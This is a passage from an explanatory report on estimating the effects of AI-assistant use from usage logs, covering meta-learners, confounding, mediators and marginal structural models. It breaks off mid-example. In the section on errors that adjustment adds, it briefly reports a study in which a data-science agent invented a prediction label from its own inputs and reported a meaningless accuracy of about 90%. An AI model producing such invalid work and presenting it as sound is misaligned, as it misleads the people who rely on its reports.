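Let n be the number of treated cases and m the number of untreated ones. Suppose the effect is a linear function of the characteristics, and the mean squared error of μ̂₀ falls at least as fast as m⁻ᵃ for some a > 0. Then an X-Learner that uses linear regression in its second stage and puts all its weight on τ̂₁ has a mean squared error of at most

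C(m⁻ᵃ + n⁻¹)

where C is a constant. The T-Learner has to estimate μ₁ from the n treated cases alone, so in general its error falls only as fast as m⁻ᵃ + n⁻ᵃ.

When outcomes follow an irregular but continuous curve in one characteristic, the best possible a is 2/3. With 1,000 accepted cases, n⁻ᵃ is then 0.01 and n⁻¹ is 0.001, a tenfold difference ignoring constants. Getting the full benefit also requires m⁻ᵃ to be as small as 0.001, which takes about 32,000 cases without acceptance. The same result holds with the two groups swapped, for logs in which people accept nearly everything.

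Künzel and colleagues conjecture that the X-Learner has a similar advantage for effects of other shapes, but they prove it only for linear ones. They also show that the T-Learner and X-Learner learn at the same rate when the effect has no simple structure and the outcomes follow irregular continuous curves.

Their simulations are consistent with this. In one, only 1% of cases received the treatment, outcomes depended on 20 characteristics, and the effect was either 0 or 8 depending on just one of them. The X-Learner was much more accurate than the S-Learner and T-Learner. Another simulation was based on a real experiment on voter turnout, where about one person in six had received a mailing. All three methods gave similar estimates on the full data of 229,461 voters, but in small samples the X-Learner had the lowest error and the T-Learner the highest. The S-Learner was usually the most accurate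 when the true effect was zero, and the T-Learner did especially well when treated and untreated outcomes depended on the characteristics in unrelated ways. Künzel and colleagues conclude that no method is always best, and suggest using the X-Learner by default unless there is strong reason to think the effect is mostly zero.

### Correcting outcome models with the propensity score

The X-Learner uses the propensity score only to choose weights. The DR-Learner, whose name stands for "doubly robust", uses it to correct errors in the outcome models. In the version Kennedy analyses, the analyst fits ê, μ̂₀ and μ̂₁ on part of the data, then computes a stand-in for the effect, called a pseudo-outcome, for each case in the rest:

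φ̂ = μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + (W − ê(X)) / [ê(X)(1 − ê(X))] × (Y − μ̂_W(X))

Here μ̂_W is the outcome model for the group the case belongs to. The first two terms are the T-Learner's estimate. The last term is the outcome model's error on this case, multiplied by 1/ê if the suggestion was accepted or by −1/(1 − ê) if it was not. A final model predicts φ̂ from the characteristics.

For the new staff, the true effect is 10. Suppose the model for accepted cases predicts 65 instead of 70, so the T-Learner estimates 5. The outcomes of the 20 workers who accepted are then 5 points above their predictions on average. The DR-Learner multiplies each error by 1/0.2 = 5, and averaging over all 100 new workers adds 20 × 25 / 100 = 5 points, which brings the estimate back to 10. If the outcome models are right but the propensity model gives 0.4 instead of 0.2, the errors average zero, so multiplying them by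 the wrong weights still adds nothing on average.

| Estimated effect for new staff | T-Learner | X-Learner | DR-Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models right | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outcome model wrong | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Propensity model wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 8 | 7.5 |

The X-Learner's error in the second row is small because it puts little weight on the faulty model. If the model for workers who did not accept were 5 points too low instead, the X-Learner would return 14, while the DR-Learner would still return 10. Kennedy notes that none of the methods in Künzel and colleagues' paper is doubly robust. But double robustness offers no guarantee when both models are wrong, and in the last row the DR-Learner does slightly worse than the X-Learner.

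Kennedy proves a general version of this. Up to a constant, the DR-Learner's mean squared error is at most that of an ideal regression with access to the true individual differences, plus a product:

(squared error of ê) × (squared error of μ̂₀ and μ̂₁)

If two models each have an error of 0.01, the product of their errors is 0.0001, so two mediocre models can yield a good estimate of the effect. In Kennedy's simulations with 2,000 cases and a jagged outcome curve, the X-Learner's error fell between those of the T-Learner and the DR-Learner.

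Double robustness protects against a mistake in modelling the logged fields, but it cannot make up for a field that was not logged, because that field is missing from both the propensity model and the outcome models.

The correction can also produce extreme values when groups are unequal. Suppose an experienced worker accepted the drafts and scored 87, five points above the mean of 82. The propensity score is 0.05, so the pseudo-outcome is 2 + 5/0.05 = 102 points, on a scale that only goes up to 100. The X-Learner's imputed effect for the same worker is 87 − 80 = 7. The extreme values average out over many workers, but a log with ten accepters has too few for this to happen.

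### Residuals and causal forests

Nie and Wager's R-Learner removes what the characteristics predict before it looks for an effect. Let m(x) be the mean outcome of cases with characteristics x, whether or not people accepted. Under unconfoundedness,

Y − m(X) = (W − e(X)) τ(X) + ε

where ε is noise with mean zero. The left side is how far the outcome exceeded expectation, and W − e(X) is how far acceptance exceeded expectation. The R-Learner estimates m and e, then chooses the function τ that minimises

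Σ [(Y − m̂(X)) − (W − ê(X)) τ(X)]²

plus a penalty for complexity. Among new staff, m is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60 = 62. Accepters score 8 points above that and accept 0.8 more than expected, and 8/0.8 = 10. Those who did not accept score 2 points below and accept 0.2 less than expected, which also gives 10.

If the penalty is strong enough to force a single effect for everyone, the R-Learner returns 7.0, as the simple regression did earlier, instead of the true average of 4.7. This happens because it gives more weight per worker to groups in which acceptance is more evenly split. The 100 new workers get a total weight of 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16, while the 200 experienced workers get only 200 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5.

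Nie and Wager's main theoretical result is for R-Learners that use penalised kernel regression, a form of smooth regression. They prove that, under regularity conditions, such an R-Learner can match the error rate of an ideal version that knows m and e exactly, even if it estimates m and e much less accurately than it estimates the effect. They advise choosing the model for the effect separately from the models for m and e. They tested this on records of phone calls urging people to vote. The experimenters had called some kinds of voter more often than others, so a raw comparison suggested that a call raised turnout by 4 percentage points, while a proper adjustment put any effect below 1 point. Nie and Wager then added an artificial effect of known size to the data. They modelled turnout and the chance of a call with boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. When they modelled the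 effect with the lasso, a linear regression that drops weak terms, the mean squared error was 0.00047, compared with 0.00123 when they used boosting for the effect as well.

A causal forest changes the base learner itself, so Künzel and colleagues don't count it as a meta-learner. An ordinary decision tree divides the data wherever this best predicts the outcome. A causal tree divides it wherever the estimated effects on the two sides differ most. In its simplest form, the rule picks the split that maximises

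n_L n_R (τ̂_L − τ̂_R)² / (n_L + n_R)²

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of cases on the left and right, and τ̂_L and τ̂_R are the estimated effects there. For the 300 workers, a split by tenure scores 100 × 200 × (10 − 2)² / 300², or about 14.2. A split by a characteristic that has nothing to do with the effect would score close to zero. The forest averages many such trees. Künzel and colleagues left causal forests out of their simulation with confounding, because the original version was not designed for it. A 2019 version, Nie and Wager note, grows its trees from the same kind of residuals as the R-Learner and copes better.

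A Bayesian causal forest uses one set of trees for the outcome without treatment and another for the effect, so the analyst can smooth the effect more heavily than the outcome. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (Aguilar, Klippert and colleagues, 2026) limits the total variation each effect tree can express, however many branches the tree has. In the paper's simulations, this limit reduced spurious differences in the effect and helped most when real differences were confined to a few kinds of case.

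### Comparisons between learners

Published comparisons disagree about which estimator performs best. *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (Okasa, 2022) reviews several in which the DR-Learner and R-Learner had the lowest errors, and notes that methods that model both the outcome and the treatment tend to be more robust. Okasa also ran simulations, with up to 32,000 cases, to test how the data should be split. If the same cases are used to train the outcome models and compute the imputed effects, overfitting in the models carries over into the effects. Cross-fitting avoids this by training on one part of the data, computing effects on another, then swapping the parts and averaging the results. In the simulations, cross-fitting helped in large samples, but using all the data at once worked better in small ones. In a usage log, an analyst should also keep all of one person's entries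 in the same part. Otherwise, a model can learn a worker's habits from one part and appear to predict them in the other.

In the most relevant recent test of unequal group sizes, *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (Klippert, Friedrich and Pauly, 2026) compared six meta-learners on simulated patients who could die of more than one cause. When only 8% of patients received the treatment, most methods became less accurate, but the X-Learners deteriorated only slightly. The R-Learners and some of the DR-Learners often returned the same effect for every patient. A firm that wants to know which staff benefit from an AI tool could not use such a result, and could easily mistake it for evidence that everyone benefits equally. The ranking may not hold exactly for a log of customer ratings, which lacks some of the complications of survival data.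 But the pattern is what we would expect from the formulas, since the DR-Learner divides by small propensity scores and the X-Learner does not.

Small differences between methods on standard benchmarks are not very reliable. The method in *Bayesian X-Learner* (Uehara, 2026) had the lowest average error on a popular benchmark, but its lead over the ordinary S-, T- and X-Learners was not statistically significant, and the methods' ranking changed when the number of runs rose from five to ten.

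### How uncertain the estimates are

A firm deciding whom to train, or whom to take off the AI, needs to know how far off each estimate could be. The basic meta-learners give each estimate as a single number, so analysts usually add an interval with the bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis on random resamples of the data and forms the interval from the spread of the results. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time.

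Künzel and colleagues tested bootstrap intervals on simulated data based on the voter experiment, with 50,000 training cases. None of the S-, T- or X-Learner intervals reached 95% coverage. The bootstrap captures how much estimates vary between samples, but not the bias that smoothing introduces. For more than 11% of voters, the X-Learner's bias exceeded 15 percentage points, compared with an average effect of about 8 points in the experiment.

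They then broke the overlap condition by putting everyone aged 30 to 40 in the untreated group. The intervals for that age group became narrower, and far fewer of them contained the true value. They should have become very wide, because the data no longer contained any information about the effect on that group. The same could happen with workers who never accept a suggestion, so an analyst cannot rely on wide intervals to reveal a lack of overlap.

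With less data, coverage for some people can be far below the average. *Causal machine learning for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2024) tested 95% intervals for three variants of the DR-Learner on data with some missing outcomes. In one setting with 400 cases, average coverage was between 64% and 79%. For the individuals with the lowest coverage, the interval contained the true effect in at most 3% of simulations.

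All these intervals are for the CATE, which is a group mean. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) points out that one person's effect can lie well outside even a perfect interval for the group mean, and uses conformal inference to build wider intervals meant to contain the individual effect. In ordinary prediction, conformal inference sets aside some cases, measures the model's prediction errors on them, and widens the intervals until they would have covered, say, 90% of those cases. Those errors can't be measured for individual effects, because nobody's effect is ever observed. Researchers substitute pseudo-outcomes or predicted outcomes, and the coverage guarantee then rests on further assumptions.

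*Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. An example from Künzel and colleagues shows why. Suppose every outcome is +1 or −1 with equal chance, with or without treatment. In one world the treatment changes nobody's outcome, and in another it reverses everyone's. The data look identical in both. A narrow interval around zero covers every individual effect in the first world and none in the second, where each effect is +2 or −2. An interval that is reliable in both worlds has to span the entire possible range, so it gives the firm no information about individual effects.

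Even when conformal intervals work on average, they can fail for particular kinds of people. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026) reports simulations of an existing conformal method based on doubly robust pseudo-outcomes. With a target of 90%, the method's coverage was 94.5% overall but 62.3% in the worst-covered tenth of cases, grouped by their characteristics. The paper's own method gives more weight to cases similar to the one being estimated, so that the coverage guarantee applies among similar cases as well as across the whole population.

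Extreme outcomes can also make estimates seem more certain than they are. Logs of task times often contain such outcomes, for example when someone leaves a task open overnight. Uehara's version of the X-Learner limits their influence, but when a fifth of the simulated data was contaminated, its 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 83% of 30 runs. Repeating the first-stage models and pooling the results raised coverage to 95%.

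These tests also assume that cases are independent, which fails when the same developer sees many suggestions. With ten thousand suggestions shown to fifty developers, an analyst who resamples single suggestions instead of whole developers will usually get intervals that are too narrow.

### The two conditions

Künzel and colleagues state that estimating the CATE requires overlap and no hidden confounders. An analyst can examine overlap by checking the estimated propensity scores and counting the accepted and unaccepted cases in each group. The experienced staff above have a propensity score of 0.05 and ten accepters, so that group has some overlap, but not much.

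No meta-learner checks for hidden confounders. The S-, T-, X-, R- and DR-Learners all take the recorded characteristics, the treatment and the outcome as inputs, and a log can supply all three while omitting a confounder. Testing the models on fresh data does not reveal the omission, because those data also show only one potential outcome for each case. Kennedy notes that the DR-Learner's error bounds hold whether or not the causal assumptions do. The bounds apply to the estimated difference in mean outcomes between treated and untreated cases with the same recorded characteristics. Whether the treatment caused that difference depends on how people came to accept the suggestions, and Künzel and colleagues advise great caution when the treatment was not randomly assigned.

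## Why accepted suggestions come from different people and tasks

Whether people accept a suggestion depends on their skill, the difficulty of the task, the quality of the suggestion, how rushed they are, how well the AI did last time and what their manager wants. Most of these factors also affect how well the work turns out. If the log omits one that does, a short formula gives the size and direction of the resulting error in the estimated effect of accepting.

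### The bias from one hidden confounder

Take a confounder U with two values, such as strong (U = 1) and weak (U = 0). Let γ be the difference it makes to performance without the treatment:

γ = E[Y(0) | U = 1] − E[Y(0) | U = 0]

Let p₁ be the share of strong workers among accepters and p₀ their share among everyone else. If skill is the only confounder, accepters would have averaged E[Y(0) | U = 0] + γp₁ without the AI, and the others average E[Y(0) | U = 0] + γp₀. Subtracting the second from the first gives the selection term:

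bias = γ(p₁ − p₀)

This is the confounder's effect on the outcome times its imbalance between the two groups. In the earlier example of a thousand workers, strong workers score 20 points more than weak ones. They make up 100 of the 500 accepters and 400 of the 500 others, so the bias is

20 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −12

which is the whole of the observed gap. By the same formula, a confounder with a huge effect on performance does no harm if it is equally common in both groups. Sensitivity analysis uses formulas of this kind in reverse, to ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away.

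When the log records other characteristics, the formula applies separately to each group of cases that share them, and each group has its own γ and imbalance.

### The X-Learner on the same workers

With no skill field, the X-Learner's first stage can only predict the group means, 64 for accepters and 76 for the others. The imputed effects of Künzel and colleagues are then:

| | Accepters: Y − 76 | Others: 64 − Y |
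|---|---|---|
| Strong workers (80) | 4, for 100 workers | −16, for 400 workers |
| Weak workers (60) | −16, for 400 workers | 4, for 100 workers |
| Mean | −12 | −12 |

Whatever weight g the third stage uses, the result is

g × (−12) + (1 − g) × (−12) = −12

The two halves would agree however bad the confounding was, because both subtract the same two group means. The DR-Learner also returns −12, because the errors it corrects average zero within each group. The R-Learner does too, because accepters score 6 points below the overall mean of 70 and accept 0.5 more than expected, and −6 divided by 0.5 is −12.

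Hidden confounding can also make an effect appear to differ between groups of people when it does not. Suppose the firm has a second office of a thousand workers, where strong and weak staff both accept with probability 0.5. An X-Learner that uses the office as a characteristic will estimate an effect of −12 in the first office and zero in the second. A manager could reasonably conclude that only the first office should lose the tool, although the tool has no effect in either.

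### A rough measure of skill

Suppose the firm uses past ratings to label each worker as strong or weak. The label is right for 80% of strong workers and 80% of weak ones, with errors unrelated to acceptance. Among the 500 workers labelled strong, the counts are:

| Labelled strong | Accept | Do not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Really strong | 80 | 320 |
| Really weak | 80 | 20 |
| Mean score | 70 | 78.8 |

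The gap is −8.8, and it is also −8.8 among workers labelled weak. Adjusting for a label that is right four times out of five has removed only about a quarter of the bias. Better labels help slowly:

| Workers labelled correctly | Estimated effect (true effect: 0) |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | −12 |
| 80% | −8.8 |
| 90% | −5.6 |
| 95% | −3.2 |
| 100% | 0 |

A second label, also 80% accurate and with independent errors, would change the estimate from −8.8 to −6.4. Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because a worker who has had an unlucky run of customers may have both poor ratings and a poor review from the boss. Adding more such fields to a log is worthwhile, but the estimate can shrink as they are added and still be wrong.

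### When the sign reverses

Now suppose that strong workers accept with probability 0.8 and weak ones with probability 0.2, and that accepting really does cost 5 points of unaided performance. The accepters are 400 strong workers scoring 75 and 100 weak workers scoring 55, an average of 71. The others are 100 strong workers scoring 80 and 400 weak workers scoring 60, an average of 64. The log shows a gain of 7 points:

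−5 + 20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 7

An employer would read this as evidence that the AI builds skill, even though it is eroding everyone's skill. The direction of selection therefore matters, and the available studies suggest it varies with the tool and how use is defined.

### Skill

Less experienced people tend to accept more suggestions. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) divided nearly a million GitHub Copilot users into fifths by their activity on GitHub before they got the tool. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most active 26.2%. The difference was larger at Taobao, where the lowest-rated fifth of workers used the draft in 39% of chats and the highest-rated fifth in 18%. If the people who accept less are also better at the job, p₁ − p₀ is negative and the AI looks worse than it is.

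The Copilot gap is too small to cause much bias by itself. If both fifths saw the same number of suggestions, the active developers would account for 45% of the accepted suggestions and 52% of the rejected ones. Even with a skill difference of 20 points, the bias would be only about −1.4 points. But a study of deskilling compares people rather than single suggestions, and acceptance rates vary much more between individuals than between those group averages. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) followed 21 programmers, whose acceptance rates ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%. If skill accounts for much of that spread, sorting people into heavy and light users could produce a far larger skill imbalance.

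Skilled people may be more likely to try a tool. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied which Microsoft engineers took up Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had created none. If half of the engineers with no pull requests tried it, about 57% of the more active group would have. Compared with mid-level engineers, engineers one grade higher had 22% higher odds, and the two most junior grades had 13% and 14% lower odds.

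An AI that neither helps nor harms might therefore appear to help if an analyst defines treatment as "has used the agent", and to harm if the analyst defines it as "accepted this suggestion". The two tools also require different skills. One Microsoft developer thought agents suited senior staff, who can divide work into small pieces and check what comes back. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 20 professionals who did one data-science task with the same agent. Experts more often split up the problem and examined the output, while novices more often left substantive decisions to the agent.

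### Task difficulty

Hard tasks lower everyone's performance. If people also accept more suggestions on hard tasks, the harm caused by difficulty will be wrongly attributed to the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that people without expertise rely more on AI advice, especially as tasks grow more complex. The estimated effect of accepting suggestions would then be biased downward, more so for novices than for experts.

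The opposite may be true in the coding log that Jiang and colleagues analysed. Accepted suggestions came from projects with less existing code ahead of the cursor, perhaps because developers welcome help when they are starting a new file or feature. If starting a file is easier than changing old code without breaking it, developers are accepting suggestions on easier work, and the bias is positive.

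At Taobao, recorded features of the task made little difference to whether a given worker used the draft. Ni and colleagues found that use was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points higher in each of the named issue categories, such as refunds and repairs, than in the miscellaneous one. It was 0.8 points higher when the customer was making contact for the first time. Returning customers probably have harder problems, so this pattern makes the AI look very slightly more helpful than it is, but an analyst can adjust for it. Unrecorded difficulty is more of a concern, because two refund chats can look identical in the log even if one customer has a receipt and the other is angry and has lost theirs.

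### The quality of the suggestion

People try to accept good suggestions and reject bad ones, which causes an error of a different kind. Suppose every task would score 60 without the AI. Half of the suggestions are good and add 10 points if accepted, and the other half are bad and subtract 10. Workers accept 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad. The accepted cases average

60 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 66

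and the rejected cases average 60. The selection term is zero here, because all the tasks would have scored the same without the AI, and the 6-point gap is the true effect on the cases where people accepted. But the average effect over all cases is zero. A firm that saw the 6 points and told its staff to accept everything would gain nothing.

Adjusting for quality is difficult because logs rarely measure it. Jiang and colleagues think acceptance depends most on how well the suggested code matches what the developer intends, which nobody can observe when the tool generates the code. The code editor's version was the only feature of the immediate situation that clearly separated accepted from rejected suggestions. At that company, newer editor versions came with newer versions of the model, and acceptance was lower in the newer versions. The company attributed this to the model having been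 trained on older data, which made it fit current code less well.

Version is easy to log, but it changes over time, and developers also gained experience over the six months of the log. Ignoring dates would therefore mean comparing many accepted suggestions from early months with many rejected ones from later months, when the work may be better simply because the developers had improved.

### Effort and time pressure

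People who try hard may check suggestions more carefully, reject more of them and also do better work. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), when AI advice was available, participants who could earn money for correct answers were more likely to override it and gave more correct answers. Usage logs don't record motivation, so an analyst who sees good work alongside low acceptance might credit the low acceptance and underestimate the effect of accepting suggestions.

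Haste probably biases the estimate in the same direction in some settings. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 participants made pathology assessments with AI advice, with and without a time limit. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully, their average rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. Hurried people make more mistakes with or without AI, so the AI would look worse than it is.

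At Taobao, however, the bias from a heavy workload would be slightly in the opposite direction, because each additional open chat lowered the chance that a worker used the draft by 0.6 percentage points. The results may differ because participants in the pathology study received the advice as part of the task, while a busy Taobao worker had to read a separate box. An analyst therefore can't assume that workload biases every log in the same direction.

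Whether a developer accepts a suggestion also depends on the moment it appears. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions* describes a filter that uses typing speed, pauses and editing activity to predict whether a developer will want a suggestion, and withholds the request if not. After the filter was introduced, acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2% while requests fell by about 35%. Even if the filter had blocked none of the suggestions people would have accepted, removing 35% of the requests would only have raised acceptance to about 28% (18.4 / 0.65). Something else must have contributed, perhaps growing familiarity with the tool, and with only nine active developers, one or two enthusiasts could have moved the figure. Filters like this also make logs harder to analyze, because moments when the developer was struggling or typing fast may never be recorded.

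### Trust built on earlier results

A person's experience with the AI affects what they accept next. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a 50-cent reward for success. People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates they saw, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell much less with errors than the odds justified.

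Differences in how well the AI suits people's work can confound the estimate. A developer who writes standard web pages gets better suggestions than one who maintains an obscure in-house system, and so comes to trust them more and accept more of them. If the first developer's work is also easier to do well, with or without AI, the estimated effect of accepting suggestions is too high.

People's trust in an AI depends on its accuracy only when they find out whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted their reliance on an adviser only after learning the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A programmer whose tests fail gets feedback within minutes, whereas a worker who sends a customer a bad reply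 may never learn that it was bad.

Trust may mostly reflect temperament where feedback is poor. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Trusting people might accept more suggestions and also check less of their other work, which would bias the estimated effect of accepting suggestions downwards.

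Surveying staff about their trust would only partly solve this. Ma and colleagues observed 20 professionals and found that their stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work.

### Managers who mandate, reward or watch

Managers influence both how much people use the AI and how well they work. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers whose direct manager used Copilot CLI had 82% higher odds of trying it. The odds were 216% higher for engineers when over a quarter of the colleagues under their manager's manager used it. These figures may reflect imitation, instructions from above, or similar people working together, and the study could not separate these explanations. If managers who adopt tools early also run better teams, the estimated effect of the AI will include the effect of good management.

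Requiring employees to use AI can make the usage logs themselves unreliable. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month, with fines for repeated failure. Among those who used it at all, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Of all queries, 31% were repeats or unrelated to work. An analyst who used the query count as the treatment would have measured compliance with the quota as much as use of the AI.

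The company later cut the target to 100, and its branches made the change at different times. Gong and colleagues compared branches that had changed with those that had not, and estimated that the lower target reduced queries by 30% and raised monthly sales per salesperson by 7%. About 90% of the lost queries were repeated or off-task, and useful queries hardly changed, so sales probably rose because salespeople had stopped wasting time on the quota. An analyst whose log omitted the target would see sales rising as AI use fell, and could conclude that the AI was bad for sales.

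People may accept fewer AI suggestions when they are being watched. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations and told a random group that an evaluator would see how often they changed their answers to match the AI. This group switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for workers whose reliance stayed private, and their accuracy was 76.4% instead of 79.1%. In ordinary firms, managers may watch struggling staff most closely. Those staff would then accept fewer suggestions and also perform worse for reasons besides accepting less, which would make acceptance look more beneficial than it is. Some might also retype a suggestion instead of accepting it, and many logs would count that as a rejection.

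### Errors that adjustment adds

Adjusting for a mediator, a variable through which the treatment acts, can make an estimate worse, even though adjusting for more variables is the usual response to confounding. Practice is an obvious mediator for deskilling. Suppose that over some months people who use the AI write code by hand for 40 hours, people who don't use it do so for 100 hours, and every ten hours of practice adds a point to the unaided score. The AI then lowers its users' scores by 6 points. Coding logs often record how much code a developer writes by hand, so an analyst might add that as a control. Comparing users with non-users who practised equally long would then give an effect of zero, because it removes the difference in practice that lowered the users' scores.

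The adjusted estimate could even turn positive. An AI user who still writes code by hand for 100 hours is unusual, and may be exceptionally keen. If keenness also improves the score, AI users will do better than non-users with the same hours. It is safer to adjust only for characteristics that the treatment cannot have changed, normally those recorded before it began.

Restricting the analysis to people who kept using the AI causes a similar problem, even if the AI was first assigned at random. Suppose a firm gives the AI to 250 strong and 250 weak workers chosen at random, and the AI has no effect on skill. After three months, 80% of the strong workers still use it but only 40% of the weak ones do. These 200 strong and 100 weak workers average 73.3 on an unaided test, while the control group averages 70, so the AI appears to have added 3.3 points. Microsoft's data suggest that such selection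 is realistic. Engineers who had created at least two pull requests a week had 31% higher odds of still using Copilot CLI regularly in their first two weeks than those who had created none. Gong and colleagues avoided the problem in their main counts by including inactive employees as having made zero queries.

A third mistake is to score the joint output of person and AI as if it were the person's own. Ma and colleagues asked participants to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. Without guidance, the agent invented a label from the same variables it then used for prediction, so its reported accuracy of around 90% or more was meaningless. Eleven of the 15 notebooks that contained a trained model had this flaw. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work, so they would have scored highly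 on a log-based measure of completion. The researchers gave participants two further tasks without the AI to see what they could do themselves.

Even a real improvement in work done with AI may not carry over to work done without it. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no average gain.

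Joint output is also a misleading control for skill. Suppose a worker scores 60 alone and 75 with the AI. An analyst who wants to compare people of equal skill matches this worker with a non-user who scored 75 last quarter. On a later unaided test, the worker scores 60 and the non-user scores 75. The analyst concludes that using the AI lowered the worker's skill by 15 points, although it hasn't changed.

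### When falling skill leads to more use

So far, we have treated skill as something people have before they use the AI. But if using the AI erodes skill, people who lose skill may rely on the AI more, which would erode their skill further. A rise in use is not enough to show that this is happening. At Taobao, use rose steadily over the four-week trial, which Ni and colleagues attribute to workers getting used to the tool. That explanation is more plausible than skill loss over four weeks, but over two years either could produce the same upward trend in a log.

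Suppose a thousand equally skilled workers each toss a coin to decide whether to use the AI in the first quarter. The firm then tests everyone without the AI. Of the 500 users, 200 score 80 and 300 score 60. Of the 500 non-users, 400 score 80 and 100 score 60. In the second quarter, workers who scored 80 use the AI with probability 0.2, and those who scored 60 use it with probability 0.8. Using the AI in the second quarter lowers a worker's score by another 5 points on a final test, which is also taken without the AI.

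First-quarter use lowered the average from 76 to 68, a loss of 8 points, so using the AI in both quarters costs 13 points in total. The log contains these workers at the two extremes:

| | Midpoint score 80 | Midpoint score 60 | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI in both quarters | 40 workers, now 75 | 240 workers, now 55 | 57.9 |
| Used it in neither | 320 workers, still 80 | 20 workers, still 60 | 78.8 |

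A direct comparison gives a loss of 21 points, which is too large because workers who had become weak by the midpoint were more likely to keep using the AI. The natural remedy, a regression that includes the midpoint score, misses the 8 points lost from first-quarter use. Workers with the same midpoint score differ at the end only by their second-quarter use, so the regression gives zero for the first quarter and −5 for the second.

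Neither analysis can be right, because the midpoint score is both a confounder for second-quarter use, so the analyst has to adjust for it, and a mediator for first-quarter use, so the analyst must not. A more flexible regression doesn't resolve this conflict, and neither does an X-Learner that includes the midpoint score as another characteristic.

A marginal structural model handles the two roles separately. The analyst first gives each worker a weight equal to one divided by the probability of the choices that worker made, given their history up to each choice. In the example, the coin toss is the same for everyone and can be left out. Someone who scored 80 and then used the AI had a probability of 0.2 of doing so and gets a weight of 5, while someone who scored 60 and used it gets 1/0.8, or 1.25. The 40 and 240 workers in the first row now count as 200 and 300, which is the mix of scores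 that first-quarter use produced. Their weighted mean is

(200 × 75 + 300 × 55) / 500 = 63

The second row becomes 400 and 100, with a mean of 76. The difference is −13, the correct answer. The analyst then fits a simple model to the weighted data:

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are 1 if the worker uses the AI in that quarter and 0 if not, and Y is the final unaided score. The model gives β₀ = 76, β₁ = −8 and β₂ = −5. The midpoint score is used only to calculate the weights, which remove the confounding without hiding the harm from using the AI in the first quarter.

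To use this method, the firm must measure unaided skill before each new period of use and add the result to its usage log. The log must also include everything else that affects both later use and later performance, at every stage. If it leaves out an illness or a change of manager in the second quarter, the estimate could be biased even if use in the first quarter was random. The model for the probability of use must also be correct.

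Overlap must also hold at every step, which is harder over long histories. A worker who had a 0.2 chance of using the AI each month and used it every month for a year would get a weight of 5¹², about 244 million. Analysts usually reduce such weights by replacing the 1 in the numerator with the probability of each choice given past use alone. But this doesn't help if everyone whose skill has fallen uses the AI for everything, because the data then include no workers with reduced skill who work without it.

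## Whether statistical adjustment recovers experimental results

Analysts cannot tell from a log alone whether adjustment has removed the selection bias, but they can test adjustment against a randomised experiment. They replace the experiment's control group with untreated people who were not randomly assigned, then estimate the effect again, adjusting for differences between the groups. If the adjusted estimate matches the experimental one, adjustment worked in that case.

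In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde ran this test on an American job-training programme by replacing the experiment's control group with people from national datasets (Imbens and Xu, 2024, *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*). The experiment had found that training raised men's yearly earnings by about $886. With the replacement group, the standard regressions often gave large negative effects and disagreed widely with one another.

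### 663 advertising experiments

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) applied the test to 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States. The median experiment lasted 30 days and had 7.4 million users. Facebook randomly put each eligible user in a test group, which could see the ad, or a control group, which could not. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad. The others didn't visit Facebook at the right moments, didn't scroll far enough, or saw a rival's ad that had won the auction for the slot.

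An invented campaign shows how the comparison works:

| | Share of the group | Bought the product |
|---|---|---|
| Test group, saw the ad | 80% | 1.2% |
| Test group, did not see it | 20% | 0.6% |
| Whole test group | 100% | 1.08% |
| Control group | 100% | 1.00% |

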